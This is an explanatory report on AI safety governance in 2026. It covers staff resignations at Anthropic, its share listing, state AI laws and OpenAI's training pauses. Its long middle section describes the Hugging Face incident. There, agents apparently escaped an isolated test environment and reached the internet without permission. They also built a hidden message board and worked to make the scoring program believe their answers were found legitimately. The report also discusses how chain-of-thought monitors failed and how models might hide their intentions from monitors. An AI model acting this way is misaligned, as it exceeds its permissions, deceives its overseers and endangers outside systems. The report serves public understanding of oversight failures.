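Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026, two weeks before the policy changed. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* quotes the warning in his resignation letter about AI and "a whole series of interconnected crises unfolding in this very moment". He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the organisation. PC Gamer reports that the letter praised Anthropic at some length. The letter is evidence that a senior safety researcher felt pressure on his values. Many commentators suspected that he had left over compromises on safety, but the letter does not identify a decision that he opposed.

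Jacob Coxon was more direct when he resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post that Harici reproduces. He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that they were focused on beating each other. He also asked other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

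Coxon left two months before any of his equity vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes his sincerity hard to doubt, but he could still be wrong about the danger. His complaint was about the whole race rather than a particular breach of Anthropic's policy, so outsiders can't check it against a document.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, shared much of the worry but stayed at the company. The OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic had no clear solution for aligning superintelligent AI. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that he personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judged current models to be low-risk.

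Anthropic's leaders also acknowledged the danger. That September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, urged every developer to slow down, on the grounds that AI models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. The company and its critic agreed about a good deal, but not about whether Anthropic should carry on while others did.

### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sided with Coxon in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

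How much a departure achieves probably depends on the person's job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so his leaving directly removed skill from the race. A safety researcher who leaves may not slow anything, and the company loses someone who might have caught a fault. The departures of three senior safety staff from xAI, for example, did not prevent the Grok image scandal that began weeks later. But a respected safety team can make a company look more careful than it is, and people can usually speak more freely once they have left.

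Employees who stay at Anthropic have some ways to object. Under the February policy, most staff can read the unredacted risk reports, and they can report breaches anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. An employee who compared the two versions of the August report could have challenged the public wording. Anthropic also promises in the policy that no non-disparagement agreement will stop people raising safety concerns. People leaving OpenAI had no such assurance before May 2024. But objections help only if managers act on them, and the three safety employees who wrote to OpenAI's safety committee in October 2026 had already lost their jobs.

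A researcher who stays because someone less careful would take the job is reasoning much as Anthropic does about pausing. That reasoning can be correct in each case and still never give anyone a point at which to stop. Kroll and colleagues' advice to decide in advance applies here too. Before a valuable share grant is due, an employee could write down what would make them leave.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the listing

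Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company's directors from answering only to investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to list its shares on Nasdaq, the trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors but pays them nothing.

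This avoids the conflict of interest that comes with the OpenAI foundation's large stake. But OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when making decisions about safety. Anthropic, by contrast, is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". They can lawfully accept a loss for safety, but the general duty doesn't specify how large a loss to accept.

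The seven founders will also hold a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. This protects the company from outside investors who might want faster launches, but it also concentrates power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Employees will get their own class of voting shares for certain limited matters, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to defeat the board in 2023.

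Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He is more concerned about the business plan. In his reading, Anthropic plays down the danger of AI in the filing and presents recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as central to its success, warning that it will lose to its rivals without it. If so, Anthropic is telling investors that it needs the acceleration that its safety policy treats as a threshold for catastrophic risk. He also finds that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, though it will let outside evaluators into the company.

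Anthropic's spending commitments add to the pressure to keep going, although the company is not short of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion in hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, against about $800 billion committed to buying compute. These commitments are based on expected rapid growth, so a long pause would become more expensive every year.

### What state laws can enforce

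GovAI says voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for regulation, including laws in California and New York. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers.

California's law leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, which can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and justifies any material change. Anthropic doesn't use its Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with such laws, and explains in a footnote to the February version that it handles their requirements in separate compliance frameworks. California can act if Anthropic breaks the framework it published under the law, but the older promise to pause was voluntary, so Anthropic was free to withdraw it.

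New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). For Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026, a fine of that size would matter much less than the publicity.

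Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, which no other state required when the governor signed it in July 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). METR could examine Anthropic only because the company invited it, but developers can't lawfully refuse these audits. The value of the audits will depend on their scope. Anthropic's own policy already provides for a roughly annual outside review, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. Such a review could confirm that Anthropic published its August report on time without checking whether the report described the 1.97 figure fairly.

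## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and training pause of 2026

In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week. It then stopped part of its training for two weeks without an agreement that its rivals would do the same. Anthropic, however, had argued in February that a developer pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace.

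Most public information about how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings comes from the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it released on 26 August with a shorter blog post.

### Warnings from May to July

In May, AI agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in a shared file service, although OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board.

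OpenAI does not say which team noticed, whom it told or whether it could have stopped the training. The company later promised clearer rules for when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This may mean the rules were unclear in May. If so, the team may have had nobody obvious to tell, and unclear authority is a better explanation than a shortage of staff. Habit may also have contributed, since OpenAI calls cheating by models a common problem in training, and staff who often see odd shortcuts could dismiss another as a familiar nuisance. This would be normalisation of deviance, but no published evidence shows how this team reasoned.

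The second warning, on 27 June, reached people whose job was to respond. A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network, and on-call staff traced it to agents that were taking a cybersecurity test and using the message board. The staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as the on-call staff's decision, but OpenAI says they "advised", which leaves open whether someone else made the final choice.

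This mistake is easier to understand because a cybersecurity test is meant to make models attack things, so an alarm during one can seem expected. Workload may also have contributed. The alert came on a Saturday, and the next two important ones, on 5 and 19 July, came on Sundays, when companies usually have fewer people on duty. OpenAI has not said how many responders were working, how many other alerts they had, or whether they had heard about the May observation.

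The advice also put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop, as NASA had done before the Challenger launch. The test continued because nobody had shown that it had to end. OpenAI has since reversed this for its most serious alerts, and responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the file service and made it unavailable. The next day, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and closed the routes they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board.

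Two days had been enough to repair known faults, but not to work out why the models kept looking for new ones. By then two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the repair did not know about it and treated the problem as a security breach. Someone who had followed the agents since May might have recognised that the problem was the models' behaviour, which closing a few routes would not fix.

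The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a launch date is not an obvious reason for the quick restart. But research teams also have schedules, and OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or whether anyone was pressing for it. The reported break-up of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI disputes, came at the end of July, too late to explain these decisions.

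### The monitors that were not running

Before July, OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag worrying passages. It ran them on many of its large training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous.

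OpenAI may have left the monitors off partly to save compute. It estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20 per cent as much compute as running it, so a test that occupies 1,000 chips needs roughly 200 more. But the company has not given this as its reason. It may instead have thought a test was safer than training, because a test is supposed to measure a model rather than change it.

OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards. The test was meant to measure what the models could do, and a filter that blocks attacks would have hidden that. The reason does not apply to a monitor that only reads the models' reasoning and alerts staff, because such a monitor need not affect the score. Uber made a similar mistake when it filmed its test drivers but rarely watched the recordings.

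OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. That estimate is generous, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve those monitors. Even so, regular checks at the time would probably have found something. METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the models' behaviour, counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

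OpenAI had also made choices that encouraged the models to misbehave. The test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than it gives the models its customers use, and did not reliably reward them for admitting that a task was impossible. In earlier training, it had rewarded some models for reaching answers by forbidden means, because the scoring program checked only their answers.

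In the Hugging Face incident, Goodhart's law applied to a model rather than a manager. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood found the agents could produce the required answers within hours, but spent nearly all their effort trying to make it appear to the scoring program that they had found those answers legitimately. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were found, so this effort could not have raised the agents' scores.

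### What the inquiries could establish

METR and Redwood published a 91-page report, for which OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and access to staff. But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the May observation, the June alert and the repair of 5 and 6 July, as well as the later alert that finally exposed the agents. The investigators were also studying why the models behaved as they did, not why employees let the tests continue. Their report therefore cannot be used to confirm or correct what OpenAI says about its staff.

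OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. A spokesperson said in July that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). This gave the committee a chance to ask the questions that METR and Redwood could not. OpenAI has not published any findings by the committee about who knew what.

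OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have", which is closer to an admission of fault. It also wrote that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents, so its August account was not meant to be complete.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds serious weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and notes that the postmortem leaves broader questions about standards and controls unanswered. The account of the damage was also incomplete. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more cases of agents acting without permission on the internet, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

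A state investigation could go further, because attorneys general can demand emails and testimony that a company would not volunteer. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. With that evidence, they should be able to find out whether the on-call staff in June lacked time, lacked authority or were used to such alerts. In October METR also reported gaps in the system OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal agents.

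### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's response is one of the few real tests of whether a leading developer can slow down while competing for customers and preparing to sell shares.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 to 25 July | Stopped the cybersecurity test, then all training and use of the prototype responsible |
| Late July | Began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release |
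| 7 August | Found that a new model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber capability, and slowed its release |
| 18 August | Announced the pause, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run, while holding back some smaller experiments |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 25 September | Announced a second pause after another escape on 20 September |
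| Late September | Called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

During the first pause, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also reports a shift of resources towards safety. The company extended its monitors to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It had to move each kind of research into more secure test environments before restarting it. It moved safety and alignment work first, giving it the kind of priority the Superalignment team had failed to get in 2023 and 2024.

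OpenAI has not said how many people it moved. Anthropic, describing its own response to the summer's incidents, said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face breach and Astra's abilities. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". However, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had said in July that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. The dates support his account, since the pause began in late July and OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level until 7 August. The accident started the pause, and the safety test result later gave OpenAI a reason to prolong part of it.

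OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, as Forlini notes, so it was following a rule it had set in advance, at least for Astra. A government official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House it was delaying the model. But OpenAI released the model less than four weeks after the finding of 7 August. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, decided that its safeguards were good enough, and released the model two days later.

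### What it cost

OpenAI wrote that the work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the compute used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Even the higher figure is less than 0.01 per cent of the $250 billion OpenAI has agreed to spend on Microsoft's cloud services. Paused research and delayed models probably cost much more, but outsiders cannot calculate how much.

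Monitoring will continue to need compute. Unlike the 20 per cent of compute that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, the 20 per cent it estimates for monitoring grows with the work it covers, so three times as many tests need about three times as much compute to monitor. OpenAI is therefore less likely to shrink this commitment by accident, but teams may resent it more when chips are scarce. The commitment also covers only watching models, not research into making them trustworthy.

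The pause did not affect OpenAI's main source of income. Product work continued, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* emphasises that most research and deployment did too. Executives were therefore weighing safety against a future model rather than the current quarter's sales. A longer pause would have been a harder test of their willingness to put safety first.

Some of the pressure favoured slowing down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The fear of losing staff had helped to defeat the board in 2023, and this time it may have given the chief executive a commercial reason to be careful. Freedman also said that how long the effort lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard it was for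 companies to verify alignment.

OpenAI may not have taken a risk alone, because Anthropic also paused some training. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards it had described. Around the beginning of September it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents reported in late July. It did not give exact dates, so the two companies' pauses may have overlapped without the public knowing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the rivals as competing to look attentive to safety without losing customers.

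Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that pauses nobody can observe do little to reassure a competitor. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was more positive. She argued that pacing means giving safety work enough time to meet a reasonable standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period.

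### Safeguards built in a hurry

The second escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI announced its new safeguards. On 20 September, an agent taking an information-search test sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. OpenAI said the incident had "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, took this as a sign that the August improvements were insufficient.

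OpenAI reported much less harm than in July and disclosed the incident within five days. Micah Carroll, who leads its preparedness work on self-improving AI, wrote, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until further hardening. OpenAI set conditions for restarting instead of a date. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap, then have people try again to break through the system. The length of the pause therefore depended on test results, so engineers did not face the deadline that a fixed two-week pause would have set.

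Kahn could not establish whether OpenAI had found the full extent of the problem. Transluce, an independent research group, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not answered Kahn's questions about this.

Engineers who build safeguards quickly may close the route they know about and miss the next one, as OpenAI did over two days in July. In August it made much broader changes, but it still had to replace shared systems, move research to new environments and restart experiments within weeks. Any of these changes can create new faults, especially when different teams make them at the same time. OpenAI warned in its technical report that several seemingly unrelated changes over a few days can open an accidental gap.

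Tests built from the last accident have a similar weakness. OpenAI placed tempting targets around the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether a model would attack its surroundings. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual protections, tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra was better behaved in that situation, but weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary searches, one of which got past the new controls in September. OpenAI has not said which model that agent used.

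Monitoring built in a hurry can also overload the people who answer the alarms. Suppose a new system alerts staff 40 times a day, and only one alert in 400 is real. Responders would see a real case about once every ten days, among hundreds of false alarms. If they have to pause an important run whenever they are unsure, they have a reason to make up their minds quickly. After several weeks, they might dismiss alarms out of habit. OpenAI would need time to reduce the false alarms and to plant test cases to check whether staff still noticed the real ones.

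Under the new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes and gives staff another 30 to judge it, so an agent could have about an hour to act even if everyone follows the procedure. OpenAI wants the most serious alerts to stop a run automatically in future, but if many of those alerts were false alarms, they would interrupt a lot of legitimate research.

The monitors depend on models writing down what they intend. Forlini points out that research by Anthropic and others has found that a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. A rushed attempt to train away suspicious reasoning could instead teach a model to leave out the suspicious words and keep the behaviour.

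OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework during the same weeks, because much of it dated from 2023 and treated these dangers as theoretical. The framework needed updating, but changing the rules while deciding whether a new model meets them makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the new rules are better or just more convenient.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 29 September, nine days after the second escape, Stanciuc reported that OpenAI had called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety tests. This decision is better evidence than the first pause that OpenAI is willing to slow down, because the company acted on a test result before the model reached the public and gave up a product launch, not just laboratory time.

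The pause did limited harm because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the delay was probably a few weeks. In Gray Swan's December tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, less than any other model. More time produced a better model in at least this respect, but it still needed checking by someone outside the company. Shortly before its launch, SecureBio found a serious weakness in its refusal of dangerous biological requests, which OpenAI then repaired.

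### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

David Robinson, who led OpenAI's safety reports and had resigned by early October, called the company's culture "broken". In an essay for The Atlantic that month, he argued that learning by trial and error guarantees failures and that AI laboratories should be run like nuclear plants.

The first half of his argument follows from the meaning of trial and error, in which a company learns of a fault only after it has caused an accident. This is acceptable when accidents are small and reversible. As models become more capable, however, one failure may do more damage than all the earlier ones, and the company cannot count on a second attempt. OpenAI's experience fits this description closely, since it tightened its controls after the July accident and then discovered in September what it had missed.

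Running a laboratory like a nuclear plant would require no new scientific discovery. The laboratory would have to show in advance that an activity is safe, and stop when the evidence is missing. Under that rule, the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. The team that saw agents on the internet in May would have had a fixed route for reporting it, and someone independent of the research programme would have had to approve the restart in July.

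OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). The two pauses and the withheld model support the claim that it slows down. But the company decides when that is needed, and in June its staff wrongly judged that a test could safely continue. Robinson was asking for a way of working that depends less on getting such judgements right.

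His comparison is limited because nuclear engineers can calculate much of what a reactor will do, while AI researchers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The July accident happened during a test that OpenAI ran to measure danger before release. If the company refused to test until it was certain of safety, it could not learn how dangerous a model is. A workable version of Robinson's proposal would apply the strictest rules to the test environment and assume that the model inside may try to get out.

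Nuclear plants are also safer partly because outside regulators can shut them down. An AI laboratory that copied their checklists and committees, but could waive them before an important launch, would lack that outside check. Soviet nuclear plants had much the same problem before Chernobyl, so the harder part of Robinson's proposal may be finding someone to enforce the rules.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

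Calls for a joint slowdown began before the July incident, which made them more urgent. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The following week Altman and Pachocki proposed an international organisation that could slow development when safety work needed to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

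On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and over 1,300 by 4 August. Pachocki signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two other Anthropic founders. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours.

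*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it became necessary. They did not ask anyone to stop immediately. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down by itself, which is the situation race models describe. OpenAI and Anthropic showed within weeks that a company could manage a short pause, so the claim is more convincing for a slowdown lasting many months.

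The letter was only partly a staff rebellion. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, while Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit to two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Adler, who told Fortune that companies needed to go further, cofounded Guidelight. The employees' concern may still be sincere, but a letter that a company helped to write, and that asks the government to act first, is weak evidence that its executives would accept a costly limit on themselves.

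Pachocki went further in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind", writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had restarted its large training run nine days before the essay and released GPT-6 Astra three days before it. His warning is consistent with those decisions if he thought that OpenAI was no longer going at full speed, or that it could responsibly do so for a little longer.

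According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, his solution combined voluntary slowdowns and coordination with more alignment work, much of it done by automated researchers. OpenAI had given its Superalignment team much the same plan in 2023. OpenAI would now need those automated researchers to be trustworthy, but its existing agents had repeatedly broken their rules.

### What followed in Washington and the states

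The Trump administration did not take up the idea of a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Developers make the same argument about one another. A joint agreement is meant to answer that argument by making each side's restraint depend on the other's, but this would require negotiations with China and a way to check what each country was doing. The White House accord of 29 September did not limit the speed of development either.

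Some legislators were more receptive. Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey supported the letter and mandatory rules, according to his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). The state legislators who sponsored three AI safety laws called the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

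New York Assembly member Alex Bores questioned whether the companies meant what they said. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. An agreement to slow down would need outsiders to check that each company was obeying it, and audits are one way to do that. However, a company can sincerely want one national or international rule and still oppose differing state rules.

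OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, admitted to Axios in September that the company still had no such policy.
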